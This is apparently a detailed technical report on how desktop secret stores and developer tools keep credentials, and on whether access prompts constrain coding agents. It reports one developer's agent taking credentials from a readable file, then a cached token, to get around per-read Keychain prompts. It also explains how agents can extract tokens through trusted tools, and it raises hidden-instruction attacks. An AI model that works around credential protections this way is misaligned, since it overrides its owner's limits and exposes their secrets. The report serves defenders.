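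A secret store can identify sandboxed applications more reliably. In a discussion about replacing KWallet's interface, KDE's developers noted that when an application requests secrets through Flatpak's portal, a controlled channel out of the sandbox, the sandbox supplies the application's name and the application can't choose another. Commands that an agent runs in an ordinary terminal don't go through the portal.

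### Does the Secret Service route have the same approval?

KWallet has also accepted Secret Service requests since version 5.97 of KDE Frameworks, KDE's shared libraries. These requests have no field for an application's name, so KWallet can't check them against its list in the same way.

KWallet probably doesn't ask for approval when programs request secrets through the Secret Service. According to ArchWiki, KeePassXC can ask for confirmation, while GNOME Keyring and KWallet allow the same access without asking. In the thread *How can `secret-tool` commands stores/retrieves secret*, a KDE user saved and read a secret through the Secret Service with `secret-tool`, a command-line program that any script can run, while KWallet's management program showed the wallet as closed. Nobody in the thread explained the result, but it suggests that the wallet's displayed state doesn't reliably show what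 programs can read.

KDE has since rebuilt the native route so that it also depends on the Secret Service. Until 2025, one daemon, kwalletd, handled both native and Secret Service requests. Martin (2025) announced in *Towards a transition from KWallet to Secret Service* that KDE had split it into two services. The old daemon, now called ksecretd, keeps the existing storage and answers only Secret Service requests. KDE wrote a new kwalletd, which translates requests from older applications into Secret Service requests and passes them on.

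kwalletd doesn't pass the application's name to the store when it translates a request. In Martin (2024), *secretserviceclient.cpp*, kwalletd opens its own session with the store, and its function for reading a secret takes the entry's key, type, folder and wallet, but no `appid`. The caller is therefore kwalletd, whichever application made the original request. Only kwalletd could still check the application, and Martin's announcement calls it "just a thin wrapper" without mentioning such a check. Anyone who relies on the old access prompt may want to test whether it still appears.

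The change also disrupted unlocking for a while. In April 2025, PAM was still trying to start kwalletd with an option that the new version had dropped. The wallet stayed locked and logging in took 10 to 15 seconds longer, according to KDE's *kwallet-pam no longer starts kwallet*. Red Hat's *KWallet is not functional after KF 6.14 update* reports that after the update to Frameworks 6.14, some users had no wallets at all, and applications that needed one froze or failed to start.

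By January 2026, ksecretd was the default store. Plasma 6.6 added KDE-style password dialogs for oo7, the store that Fedora later adopted, but these are for unlocking the store, not for approving individual programs. Martin wants the system to be invisible except when people look up their passwords or applications save new ones. Frequent access prompts would conflict with that aim.

A participant in the forum thread on KWallet's security model gave a practical reason for not checking programs: outside a sandbox, a store can at best find the path of the calling program's file. As on macOS, that path identifies a command-line tool but not the script that ran it. KeePassXC uses this check despite its limits.

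### How KeePassXC asks about an entry

KeePassXC keeps its entries in an encrypted database with its own password. Users can make it the desktop's Secret Service provider, the program that answers Secret Service requests. Only one provider can run at a time, so users first have to turn off GNOME Keyring or KWallet's Secret Service provider. In KeePassXC's source code, the integration is off by default, but once a user turns it on, KeePassXC asks for confirmation of each access by default.

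According to KeePassXC's documentation (2025), the owner also selects which database group other programs can reach, and KeePassXC exposes every entry in that group and its subgroups. A developer could put a deployment token in a small group and leave bank passwords outside it, where Secret Service requests cannot reach them even if the developer approves every prompt.

Programs can read an exposed entry's password, user name, web address, notes, unprotected custom fields and TOTP field, which holds the one-time codes that many websites require as a second login step. If the owner keeps the password and these codes in the same entry, approving one request can release both.

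Under the Secret Service specification, a store can't respond to a read request with a prompt, so KeePassXC keeps each entry locked until the user approves access. A test in its source code shows this sequence.

1. The program finds the entry, which is marked as locked even though the database is open.
2. The program asks KeePassXC to unlock the entry. KeePassXC returns a prompt object and unlocks nothing yet.
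3. The program has KeePassXC show the prompt, and the user sees an access dialog.
4. If the user approves, KeePassXC marks the entry as unlocked for that program, which can then read it.

The program sends an unlock request, which the user sees as an access prompt. KeePassXC stores approvals separately for each client, its term for a program connected to the bus, so the same entry can be unlocked for a mail program and still locked for a script.

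The dialog identifies the program and lists the requested entries by title and user name, as an early version of its code shows (Ferrand and Aetf, 2021, *AccessControlDialog.cpp*). The user can approve some entries and refuse others. KeePassXC identifies the program by its file and its process ID, the number Linux gives each running process, rather than by a name in the request. Aetf and White (2021), in *Improve client executable path handling*, added a warning for when KeePassXC can't find a valid file.

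This is harder to fake than KWallet's `appid`, but every Python script appears as Python, as participants point out in *FdoSecrets: client fingerprinting*, a discussion among KeePassXC's users and developers. Walter's objection to GNOME's prompts, that hostile code could run under an approved program's name, applies here too.

One participant proposed storing a hash of each approved program so that KeePassXC could detect a replaced file. Another objected that the hash wouldn't detect changes to the libraries a program loads, and that each update would require a new approval. Someone also wanted the dialog to show the chain of parent processes, which would help a developer who sees a request from `secret-tool` tell whether an agent started it.

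### What "Remember" covers

In KeePassXC's dialog, the Remember box is ticked by default and "Allow Selected" is the default button, so a user who presses Enter without reading approves the selected entries and KeePassXC remembers the approval. Unlike Always Allow on macOS, the approval lasts only while both the requesting program and KeePassXC are running.

"Allow All & Future" covers every exposed entry, including ones the program hasn't requested yet. "Deny All & Future" refuses them all without another dialog, so a program can't keep prompting until the user gives in, which it could do on macOS. Both answers last until the program or KeePassXC closes, unless the user clears them earlier with the Reset button in the settings.

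How often an agent's user sees the dialog depends on which process requests the secret. `secret-tool` exits after fetching one secret, so each run has a new process ID. KeePassXC treats each run as a new client and shows the dialog again, even if the user ticked Remember the last time. An agent that runs `secret-tool` 20 times would produce 20 dialogs. A program that stays open and requests secrets itself needs only one approval. If the user approves a Python session that an agent keeps running, every script the agent later runs inside that session should have the same access.

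Some users turn confirmation off to avoid the repeated dialogs. Several changes to users' configurations, linked from the fingerprinting discussion, do this as a workaround for short-lived programs such as `secret-tool`. With confirmation off, KeePassXC authorises every client. By default it still displays a notification, but only after a program has retrieved a secret.

KeePassXC can also store secrets for KWallet's older applications. Their requests would all come from kwalletd, which keeps running in the background. If a user clicked "Allow All & Future" for one of these applications, the approval should cover the others too, because KeePassXC treats them as a single program.

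### The same request with different providers

A program that uses the Secret Service sends the same kinds of request to any provider. The table shows what happens when it requests an item that another program saved, after a normal login and with the collection or database already open.

| Provider | First read | Second read | Program shown to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNOME Keyring | No prompt | No prompt | None |
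| KDE's ksecretd | Probably no prompt | Probably no prompt | None |
| KeePassXC with confirmation on | Access prompt | No prompt if the same process is still running and the user left Remember ticked | The program that connected to the bus, such as `secret-tool` or Python |
| KeePassXC with confirmation off | No prompt, but a notification by default | The same | The program that connected to the bus |

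GNOME's keyring probably stays open when the screen locks, but KeePassXC locks its database by default, so an agent would need someone to unlock it.

Not every program can handle the confirmation step. Colomb (2025), in *Feature Request*, switched the text editor Emacs from GNOME Keyring to KeePassXC and found that password lookups worked until confirmation was turned on. They then failed silently because Emacs never triggered KeePassXC's prompt. With the same provider and setting, `secret-tool` did bring up the dialog.

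## Where do coding agents and developer tools keep their credentials?

A secret store can prompt only for the secrets kept in it. Many developer tools write their credentials to ordinary files instead, which any process running as the same user can read without going through the store. A developer who has set KeePassXC to confirm every access may still see no dialog when an agent opens a settings file that contains an access token.

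### Netwrix's review of AI tools

In May 2026, the security company Netwrix published *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets*, Darryl Baker's review of 14 popular AI tools on Windows, macOS and Linux. Baker concludes that most of their credentials end up as readable text at predictable paths in the user's home directory.

Baker's review lists storage locations for only 11 products. It describes the method in one sentence, as exploring the tools on the three systems. It doesn't give version numbers, explain how Baker confirmed each location or count the tools that use an operating-system store.

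By a rough count from the catalogue, five of the 11 products keep a login, or the key that encrypts one, in an operating-system store on at least one system: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT's desktop application and Cline, an agent that runs inside the editor VS Code. The catalogue lists mainly plain files for another four: the coding assistant Continue.dev, the agent platform OpenClaw, and the developer tools of Amazon and Google. Baker doesn't establish where the last two, the editors Cursor and Windsurf, keep the user's login.

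Even the five that use a store have plain files that contain, or could contain, credentials. Claude Desktop protects its own login with a key in the Keychain, but its settings file often holds tokens for the MCP servers the user has connected, which can together include GitHub, Slack and a company database. Netwrix also cites a Trend Micro finding that 48% of 19,402 MCP server implementations recommend storing credentials as plain text.

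Netwrix's entries for Claude Code and Copilot match the vendors' documentation, but its entry for `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, doesn't. Netwrix lists the token as plain text on all three systems. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, `gh` stores the token in the system's credential store and writes it to a plain text file only if it can't find or use that store. The catalogue also omits OpenAI's Codex, which would have supported Baker's conclusion.

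VS Code encrypts its extensions' secrets with a key in the system store. Baker writes that any program the user runs can get that key, which is right for Windows and most Linux desktops but too broad for macOS. On a Mac, VS Code is a signed Electron application like Claude Desktop, so an unrelated program that requested the key should cause an access prompt. But a malicious extension runs inside VS Code, so macOS would probably treat its request as VS Code's own.

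### Where the main tools save a login

The table shows the usual locations at the end of 2026. Git and Docker depend on how the owner installed them.

| Tool | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Keychain, or a file if the Keychain rejects the write | File | File |
| Codex | File | File | File |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line tool | Keychain | Credential Manager | Secret Service, or a file if the user agrees |
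| `gh` | Keychain, or a file if that fails | Credential Manager, or a file if that fails | Secret Service, or a file if that fails |
| Git | Keychain, with Apple's version of Git | Credential Manager, with Git for Windows | Nowhere until the owner chooses a helper |
| Docker | Keychain, with Docker Desktop | Credential Manager, with Docker Desktop | A store if a helper is installed, otherwise a file |

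**Claude Code** stores its credentials in `.credentials.json` on Linux and Windows. On Linux, the file's permissions allow only the owner's account to read it, and on Windows it inherits similar limits from the user's profile folder. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that the file also contained access tokens for several MCP servers when version 2.1.257 was checked on Linux. SecretSpec offers a competing way to store such tokens, but its finding agrees with Anthropic's documentation of the file.

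On a Mac, Claude Code also saves the login in the file if the Keychain is locked, as it may be when someone connects from another computer over SSH. The user then has to follow a recovery procedure to move the login back to the Keychain. Developers who pay through Anthropic's Console have a newer sign-in option that creates no API key. Claude Code saves that login as a "profile" in a separate configuration folder, apparently as a file even on a Mac.

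**Codex** lets the user keep credentials in a file or in the system's store, or use an automatic setting. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* lists the file as the default for the user's login. The file is called `auth.json`, and OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* warns people to treat it like a password. Tokens for MCP servers have a separate setting, which is automatic by default and appears to prefer the store. On a machine with a working store, Codex may therefore protect an MCP token, such as one for Slack, better than the user's OpenAI login.

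According to a comment in Codex's source code, added in OpenAI's *Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store*, only Codex can read credentials in the store unless the user grants access. This can be true on a Mac if Codex saves the item under its own signature, but it isn't true of Windows Credential Manager or an unlocked GNOME keyring. Someone who changes the credentials store setting on Windows therefore still gets no access prompt.

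Copilot's command-line tool and `gh` both try the secret store first, but they differ when there isn't one, which is common on a Linux server. According to GitHub's *Authentication errors*, Copilot prompts the user to choose whether to save the token as plain text, and the default is no. The manual for `gh` doesn't describe such a prompt, so a user may not know that the token is in a file unless they check its status. vix, a small coding agent, won't log in if it can't reach a store.

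Some tools also accept credentials from environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to every program it starts. They are popular for automated jobs because no one is there to unlock a secret store. Grafana Labs suggests using an environment variable if users of its command-line tool can't unlock their store. But the commands an agent runs can inherit these variables too. Codex can filter out variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before it runs a command, but the filter is off by default, according to OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration.

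### Credential helpers

Git relies on separate programs called credential helpers to store passwords. When it needs a login, it runs a helper, which finds the login and prints it for Git to read. Apple's version of Git comes with a helper for the Keychain. Git for Windows includes Git Credential Manager, which saves logins in Windows Credential Manager. On Linux, the user usually has to choose a helper. The options include one for the Secret Service, one that keeps passwords in memory for a while, and one that writes them to a plain text file.

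Docker runs packaged software in isolated containers and uses helper programs to store its logins to registries, the servers that distribute those packages. Docker Desktop normally sets up a helper that uses the system's secret store. Without a helper, Docker writes the login to its own settings file in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

A Git credential helper doesn't add its own prompt by default. It can request a login from a store that does prompt, but it then prints the login for whichever program started it, which is usually but not necessarily Git.

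### When a trusted tool works for the agent

An agent can still use a token that has been moved from a file to a secret store. The agent can run the tool that owns the token, and the store then receives the request from a program that should have access.

Suppose a developer has logged in to GitHub with `gh`, which saved the token in the system's store. The developer has also made `gh` Git's credential helper, using a command listed in GitHub's *gh-auth* (2023). An agent then changes the code and runs `git push` to upload the change.

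1. The harness starts a shell, which starts Git. Git contacts GitHub, and GitHub requires a login.
2. Git starts `gh` and gives it the name of the server.
3. `gh` requests its token from the store, either directly or through a tool that belongs to the operating system.
4. The store releases the token, and `gh` prints it for Git.
5. Git sends the token to GitHub and uploads the code. The model sees only Git's usual message that the push succeeded.

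On a Mac, no access prompt should appear, because the same program saved the token and reads it. If `gh` calls the Keychain directly, a new copy with a different signing identity may trigger the prompt again. Windows never prompts for a CredRead request. An unlocked GNOME keyring returns the token without a prompt, and KDE's ksecretd probably does too.

KeePassXC with confirmation turned on is the exception. It would show an access prompt that names `gh`, if `gh` can handle the prompt. Every push starts `gh` again, so the developer would have to approve each one. The prompt would be accurate, but it would look the same whether the agent was uploading the fix the developer wanted or sending private code to a stranger's repository. A presence check, such as a fingerprint scan, would have the same weakness because it can confirm that the developer is there but not where the code is going.

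The agent can also get the token itself. GitHub's *gh-auth* (2026) lists a command that prints the token `gh` uses, which people need for scripts that call GitHub directly. If an agent runs it, the model receives the token in the command's output. `gh` sends the store the same request as it does during a push, so the store can't allow one and refuse the other. Windows can let a program use a domain password without reading it, but only because Windows performs the login. Once a store has given `gh` a token, it can't control what `gh` does with it.

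A stricter ACL would help Claude Code on macOS but would do little to protect the `gh` token, because the agent can use `gh` to print it.

Some software shares a login in this way on purpose. According to GitHub's *Authentication methods*, programs built with the Copilot software development kit automatically use the login that the user saved through Copilot's command-line tool. If there isn't one, they can use the login from `gh`. The program's developer can turn this off. Otherwise, a new program may work without asking the user to sign in, because they signed in to Copilot months ago.

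Claude Code has an option with a similar effect. The owner can write a script that returns an API key, perhaps from a company's password vault, and Claude Code runs the script when it needs the key. This keeps the key out of Claude Code's files, but another program under the same account can normally run the script too. Baker would like MCP servers to get their tokens through helpers instead of settings files. That would make accidental leaks less likely, but an agent could still run the helper.

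A tool can require the user's approval even if the store doesn't. Claude Code, for example, has a command that prints a token valid for a year, for use in automated jobs. The command creates a new token instead of printing the saved one, and only after the user approves the request in a browser. The approval happens on Anthropic's login page, so it works the same way on all three systems. An agent that can control the user's browser might be able to approve the request itself, but one limited to the command line would have to wait for a person.

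### Is a plain file easier to watch?

Silverfort argues that storing credentials in plain files can make suspicious access easier to detect. Many companies run security software that can record which program opens a particular file, so it can raise an alert when an unfamiliar program reads Claude Code's credentials file on Linux or Windows. On a Mac, a program that requests the same credentials from the Keychain never opens such a file, so it doesn't trigger that alert. Silverfort still considers an encrypted store better in principle.

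For Linux and Windows, Silverfort mainly suggests an alert whenever a program other than Claude Code opens the file. It also suggests watching for looser permissions and for the distinctive prefix of Anthropic's tokens where it doesn't belong. If the owner changes the setting for the location of Claude Code's folder, a rule written for the usual path would miss the file.

The main rule works better against ordinary malware than against misled agents. If a misled agent reads the file with a shell command, the command runs as a separate program and should trigger the alert. But a harness may have its own tool for reading files. If Claude Code opens its credentials file with that tool, the read looks to the security software the same as the one Claude Code makes at every login.

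There would also be false alarms, since some programs have good reason to read another tool's file. IronClaw, a personal AI assistant, can reuse the login in Codex's `auth.json` so the user doesn't have to sign in twice. Backup programs also open credential files. A company would have to keep a list of exceptions for such programs.

The lack of a file matters less on a Mac because companies can watch for use of the `security` tool instead, as Silverfort advises. Windows Credential Manager is harder to monitor because any program can call `CredRead` without starting another program or opening the encrypted file itself. Defenders therefore depend on what Windows records about the request.

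An alert also arrives after the program has the token, and it helps only if someone is there to respond. Many developers, particularly those who work on their own computers, have no software that sends these alerts.

Credentials in plain files can also leak without any suspicious program. Baker notes that VS Code's settings sync uploads Cline's MCP settings to the cloud, including any tokens in them. Claude Code has a project file for MCP settings that teams are meant to share through their code repository. If a developer types a token into that file and commits it, the token stays in the repository's history even after someone deletes it from the current version. Tokens in a secret store don't end up in a repository or a synced settings file unless some program takes them out first.

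Files have the advantage that their owner can easily stop an agent from reading them. Codex's permission settings can block its sandboxed commands from reading particular paths, which is simpler than blocking access to a store that many programs share. But the block also applies to legitimate tools that the agent runs. Amazon's command-line tool, for example, will fail to deploy a website if it needs a blocked credentials file.

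For a company that monitors its computers closely, Claude Code's credential file on Linux may well be easier to defend than its Keychain item on macOS is at present, because the company can monitor access to the file. A developer without monitoring is better off with a secret store, even one that never prompts, because it keeps readable tokens out of backups, synced folders and repositories.

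## Which settings force a prompt, and what happens when an agent meets one?

Many reads from a secret store are silent, but the owner can arrange for some of them to wait for a person. macOS has three ways to do this, and Linux desktops have one. (KeePassXC's confirmation setting and Windows Hello keys do a similar job.)

| Arrangement | What causes the prompt | What the user does | How long one approval lasts | Which programs can use it |
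|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keychain item with an empty trusted list | Any program reads the item | Clicks Allow, and sometimes types a password | One read, unless the user clicks Always Allow | Any program that uses the file-based keychain |
| Separate keychain that locks after use | Any program requests an item while the keychain is locked | Types that keychain's password | Until the keychain locks again | Any program that uses the file-based keychain |
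| Data protection keychain item that requires user presence | A program with the right entitlement reads the item | Gives a fingerprint or types a password | One read, unless the program reuses the approval | Only signed programs with the right entitlement |
| Separate locked collection on Linux | A program asks the store to unlock the collection | Types the collection's password | In GNOME Keyring, until something locks the collection | Any program that can handle an unlock prompt |

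### An empty list of trusted applications

If an item's application list is empty, macOS shows an access prompt at every read, even when the program that saved the item is reading it. A developer can set an empty list when saving the item. The owner can also empty the list later in Keychain Access by choosing "Confirm before allowing access" and removing every application.

Apple's *SecAccessCreate(_:_:_:)* describes three default entries in a new item's ACL. The developer's list of trusted applications goes into the entry for sensitive operations, such as decrypting data or exporting a key. Another entry lets every program encrypt. The third controls who may change the ACL. Its list is empty by default, so an agent that tried to add a trusted application would normally cause a prompt too.

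Developers can easily confuse an empty list with a missing one. If they omit the list when they call this function, macOS trusts the calling program, which can then read the item without a prompt.

The dialog shows the developer's description of the item. Apple advises developers to give users enough information to decide, and suggests that "Server password" might be enough for an application that stores only one item. The description doesn't have to match the item's name in Keychain Access, so a user who wants to look the item up before answering may not find it.

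Clicking Allow releases the secret once. A script that starts a new read for each of 20 web requests would therefore cause 20 prompts, or up to 40 if the caller also fails the partition check. Clicking Always Allow adds the caller to the item's list of trusted applications, so its later reads no longer prompt. The protection depends on the user never clicking Always Allow, and repeated prompts give them a reason to click it.

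In return, the empty list works with almost any program, because the program needs no entitlement or special packaging. A developer can even use it to protect a token that a shell script uses.

### A separate keychain that locks after each use

Sharon's remedy for silent reads, the separate keychain for production secrets, relies on the keychain's lock rather than the trusted list to force a prompt. Credentials for test systems stay in the login keychain, where reads remain silent. Sharon's sample program unlocks the production keychain, reads one secret and locks the keychain again. If the program left it unlocked, a second read would succeed without a prompt. The keychain also locks itself after 10 seconds and when the Mac goes to sleep, in case the program fails to lock it.

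In the sample code, the program asks for the keychain's password in the terminal. If an agent skips the program and requests the secret directly, macOS displays a graphical dialog that stays open until someone dismisses it. The agent doesn't know the password, so it can't continue. A user who remembers that the program prompts in the terminal can take the dialog as a sign that something else made the request.

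The password opens the whole keychain. While it is open, another script could read any of Sharon's items through the `security` tool, because that tool created them. Locking the keychain straight after the read keeps this period short. Apple's *SFKeychainSettingsPanel* describes an automatic lock after a period of inactivity. If the program failed to lock the keychain, steady requests from another script could therefore presumably keep it open for longer than 10 seconds.

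Sharon writes that changes to the code can't bypass this protection, but that holds only while the keychain is locked. An agent that can edit the sample program could remove the step that locks the keychain, or make the program print the secret after the user types the password. Sharon does acknowledge that the keychain can't help if the user authorises a read and the agent then sends the secret somewhere else.

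A user who gets tired of typing the password might put it in a script. Any agent that can read the script can then use the password to unlock the keychain without a person. Apple's *SecurityTool/macOS/security.1* (2017), the source of the tool's manual page, calls it insecure to supply the password in the command that creates a keychain.

The owner also has to save the first secret before turning on the automatic lock. Otherwise, the keychain can lock again before the write finishes, and the password dialog keeps coming back.

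Separate keychains may not be a safe long-term choice. In macOS 12, Apple deprecated a function for creating them. Quinn's general advice to developers, in *Repeated login Keychain prompts and securityd crash after app upgrade*, is to avoid custom keychains and use the standard ones. After the update to macOS 26.4, some separate keychains rejected correct passwords in the graphical dialog, which is the only place an agent's direct request can get an answer.

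### Items that require the user's presence

In Apple's iOS sample project, when a program reads a data protection keychain item that requires a presence check, the keychain service has another part of the system display the dialog. The Secure Enclave compares the user's finger with the stored prints and returns only a pass or a fail. Neither the program nor the rest of the operating system receives the fingerprint data, so an agent can't record and reuse it.

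The dialog shows the program's name and the reason the program gives for the request. Apple's example is "Access your password on the keychain". A developer usually writes this text before the agent starts work, so it can't describe the agent's task.

How often the dialog appears depends on how the program makes its requests. According to Apple's *kSecUseAuthenticationContext*, macOS by default creates an authentication context, which is a record of a successful check, uses it for one read and discards it, so the next read needs another fingerprint. But a program can keep a context and attach it to later reads, which then succeed without asking the user.

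Apple's documentation is less clear about how long a context remains valid. A developer asked about this on Apple's forum, in *LAContext and its usage in context of Local Authentication*, and got no answer. According to an Apple conference talk quoted in the question, the approval lasts until the program invalidates the context. The developer assumes that the context also ends when the program does.

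If that is right, a command-line tool that exits after each read has to prompt the user every time. A program that keeps running could prompt for a fingerprint in the morning and read the secret until the evening without prompting again. If an agent's harness worked this way, one fingerprint check could authorize a day of reads, even for tasks the user hadn't thought of at the time.

Developers can also let a recent Touch ID unlock of the device replace the check for up to five minutes. A user who unlocks the machine and immediately starts an agent might then see no prompt for the first read. Apple says that only device unlocks count, not earlier keychain reads. The developer on the forum couldn't get the setting to work on either iOS or macOS.

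Most scripts lack the entitlement, so they can't use these items. According to *bwx-cli 2.2.0*, the command-line tool bwx checks its own signature for the entitlement when it runs and, if it finds it, upgrades its Keychain item to require a fingerprint. Otherwise the item apparently stays ordinary, so two copies of the tool can protect the same secret differently depending on who signed them.

bwx also ties its item to the fingerprints registered at the time. If the user adds a finger, the item becomes invalid and the user has to enrol again. Apple's user-presence constraint is more forgiving. The item remains available when the fingerprints change.

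An agent's own script can't find a protected item, so the agent has to run the program that owns the item, and the user then sees that program's name in the access prompt. A program that does have access can run a broad keychain search without triggering the prompt if it excludes protected items from the results.

### A separate locked collection on Linux

GNOME Keyring and KDE's ksecretd have no trusted list to empty, so users have to rely on locks. They can keep their most sensitive tokens in a second collection with its own password. If that password isn't saved in the login keyring, a person has to enter it before the first read. In GNOME Keyring, however, entering it once unlocks the collection for the whole session, so an agent's second read doesn't trigger a prompt.

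Sharon mentions GNOME Keyring and KWallet as candidates for a similar approach on Linux but gives no code for either. The owner would need a program that locks the collection after every read, as the sample program does on the Mac. KWallet comes a little closer to this behavior on its own, since it can close a wallet when the last application stops using it.

Most developer tools save their credentials in the default collection, so the owner has to move a token out by hand. If a tool later replaces an expired token, it may well save the new one in the default collection, where the next login unlocks it, and the owner would probably notice only that the prompts had stopped.

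### One developer's experience with a prompt for every read

In March 2026, Daniele Polencic published an account of trying to work with an agent under such prompts. To finish an email task, the agent took the credentials it needed from a file it could read. It apparently wasn't obeying a stranger's hidden instruction.

Polencic moved the credentials into the Keychain and required a prompt for each read, but gave up after about a day. One search could trigger a dozen prompts. If nobody saw a prompt, the command that triggered it would hang.

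Next, the agent used a cached one-hour token directly. After Polencic removed the prompts, the agent read the Keychain itself.

Programs often exchange a long-lived credential for a short-lived token and cache the token somewhere convenient. A prompt on the credential doesn't protect a token that already exists, and the agent didn't need the credential while the cached token worked. The token's one-hour limit still had some value, because a stolen copy would soon have stopped working.

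A dozen prompts for one search suggest that the email tool fetched its secret again for each step, perhaps because each step ran as a new process. If it had fetched the secret once and kept it in memory, the user would have seen only one prompt, but their answer would have covered everything the tool did afterwards.

This is one person's experience with one agent and one kind of task. It shows that an agent can get around a protected credential without being told to, and that approving every read can become unbearable within a day. It doesn't show how often agents behave this way. Another model might have stopped and asked, and a developer whose agent needed only two secrets a day might have found the prompts tolerable.

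Advice to Mac administrators supports the point that people have limited patience for prompts. Tenable's *5.4 Automatically lock the login keychain for inactivity* reproduces a security benchmark that recommends locking the login keychain after no more than six hours of inactivity. It warns that if the limit is too low for heavily used items, "the user will be annoyed and may use workarounds". Tenable's *5.5 Ensure login keychain is locked when the computer sleeps* adds that earlier editions recommended inactivity timeouts and separate keychains, and that short timeouts made users unlock the keychain often. A six-hour limit is much less disruptive, but it gives an agent most of a working day before the keychain locks.

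### When nobody is there to answer

Polencic's commands hung because nobody noticed the dialog. If the agent runs over SSH, the usual way to log in to a computer remotely, there may be no screen to show the dialog on.

*Claude Code CLI over SSH on macOS* (2025) describes an SSH session that reported a successful login and then a missing API key, because the login was stored in a Keychain that the session couldn't access. The author's fix, written with Claude Code's help in about 10 minutes, asks for the keychain password once per SSH session, before Claude Code starts. After that, any command Claude Code runs in the session can presumably read any keychain item that trusts the `security` tool.

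oldeucryptoboi reports the same failure but disagrees about the cause. In this account unlocking doesn't help, because the item's own ACL requires a dialog that SSH can't show. That explanation fits poorly with another detail in the account, which is that the same read works in a terminal on the Mac itself without any dialog. If the ACL required one, the local user should have seen it. Claude Code's item also normally trusts the `security` tool, as Silverfort found, so a locked keychain is the more likely cause.

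Access can fail even when the keychain appears unlocked. In *Keychain error -25308*, a user of aws-vault, a tool that supplies Amazon cloud credentials, got the message "User interaction is not allowed" over SSH. Keychain Access showed the login keychain as unlocked, and unlocking it from the SSH session made no difference. The same command worked when typed at the Mac's own keyboard.

Grafana's *Keychain credential storage* tells users to unlock the login keychain in the same security session that runs Grafana's command-line tool, gcx, because an unlock in another terminal might not apply. A developer who unlocks the keychain at their desk may therefore find it still locked for an agent started over SSH. This could explain some of the confusion, but the aws-vault user had tried the right session and still got the error.

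*macOS Tahoe Broke Keychain CLI Reads*, by Euda1mon1a, is the most detailed report of an unattended agent. A Mac mini ran the agent platform OpenClaw around the clock, with 25 scripts and at least 12 API keys. After the upgrade to macOS 26 (Tahoe), keychain reads through the `security` tool either returned an error or hung indefinitely, even after an unlock with the correct password. By March 2026, Euda1mon1a had found that the tool's unlock command also rejected a password known to be correct.

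Reading the secrets from Python, through a library that calls Apple's interface directly, worked in a terminal and in a background job that macOS started as a Python program. The read hung when macOS instead started a shell script that then started Python. Euda1mon1a guesses from the symptoms that the Python process had lost its connection to the part of macOS that displays dialogs, so it was waiting for a dialog that could never appear. Apple hasn't confirmed this.

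The `security` tool can't have failed on every Mac with macOS 26, because Claude Code still used it to save logins in the summer of 2026. Euda1mon1a's machine shows how such a failure affects an unattended agent.

The repair left some of the secrets less protected. Seven stayed only in the Keychain, but shell scripts needed the other five, so a Python job copied those into files when the Mac started. Only the owner's account can read the files, but the agent runs under that account. Euda1mon1a also used every installed copy of Python to save the secrets, so that each copy could read them. Any script run by one of those copies could then read them too.

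After the update to macOS 26.4, keychain reads failed for some of one company's customers. According to *SecItemCopyMatching returns errSecAuthFailed (-25293) after macOS 26.4 upgrade*, restarting the program didn't help, and Apple's own `security` tool failed too. The only remedy the company found was to lock the keychain and have the user retype the password. The company asked whether a program could detect and clear this state by itself, but Quinn's reply offered no way to do it, so an agent working overnight would have been stuck until the user returned to type the password.

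Several tools respond to these failures by storing the credential outside the secret store. Claude Code saves its login in a file if the Keychain is locked. In *errSecItemNotFound couldn't find your saved login in the macOS keychain*, a user of the code editor Cursor couldn't save a login for its command-line agent, and the support reply suggested storing it in a file as the quickest way to get working again. For the same agent over SSH, *Cursor CLI login via SSH/Mosh* suggests starting a terminal session on the Mac itself, with a program such as tmux that keeps the session running. This can let the agent keep using the Keychain.

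Other tools, such as gcx, stop with an error if the secret store is locked, and gcx doesn't write a plain text copy. If the computer has no secret store, gcx may write a new credential to a file, and it warns the user when it does. Grafana notes that a remote session on a Linux server may have no program that can answer GNOME Keyring's unlock prompt, and it explains how to check whether the collection is locked before running the command.

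From version 0.2.0 on, the key-fetching command in one Keychain tool for AI providers' keys fails with an error code in any non-interactive environment, according to *lkr-cli 0.2.1*. An agent's shell commands usually run in such an environment, so this should stop many of them from fetching a key, whether or not a person is nearby.

For an agent, an error is much better than a hang, because the harness can pass the error message to the model, which can then tell the user that it needs a password. But after an error the model can also look for the secret somewhere else, and Polencic's agent had already shown that it would use whatever credential it could find.

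### What the prompt tells the person

A person who sees every prompt may still not know how to answer. Oleksiy Kovyrin (2026), in *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, describes using the password manager 1Password with several agents at once. Its command-line tool required a fingerprint before releasing secrets. This worked well for a single command in one terminal, because Kovyrin had just typed it and knew why the prompt had appeared. But when many agents were running in parallel, a Touch ID request could have come from any of them.

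The prompt didn't show which agent was asking, which secrets it had requested, why it needed them, or which command would receive the values. Approval also opened Kovyrin's vaults for a short period, so an agent with a good reason to read one token could have read unrelated ones too.

The built-in stores answer some of these questions.

| Prompt | Program shown | Secret shown | Reason shown |
|---|---|---|---|
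| macOS access prompt | The caller, often `security` or an interpreter | The developer's description of the item | No |
| macOS presence check | The program that owns the item | Only if the program mentions it | Text from the program |
| GNOME Keyring unlock prompt | Not reliably | No, since it opens a whole collection | No |

None of these prompts identifies the agent behind the request. If two agents run the same deployment tool, their prompts look the same. The user can only tell which agent is waiting by checking what each one was doing, which probably takes up the time the agents were meant to save.

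Kovyrin responded by writing Agent Secret, a separate approval tool built on top of 1Password. Its prompt shows the exact secrets, the command that will receive them, the folder where it will run, and a reason. Kovyrin reports that a team has used it daily for months, with dozens of approvals on busy days.

Polencic, by contrast, gave up on the Keychain's prompts after a day. A single prompt from Kovyrin's tool covers a whole command and all the secrets it needs, while Keychain prompts on every read can interrupt the same command a dozen times. Kovyrin also found the prompts useful because they sometimes gave the first sign that an agent was heading in the wrong direction. Kovyrin built the tool, though, and may be more patient with it than other people would be.

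The reason in the prompt can come from the agent, so it warrants some caution. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction could give a sensible reason for a harmful request. The command and the list of secrets are better evidence, but if the command runs a long script, the user may learn little from it about what the script does with a token.

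## Can a store keep a secret from a program its owner runs?

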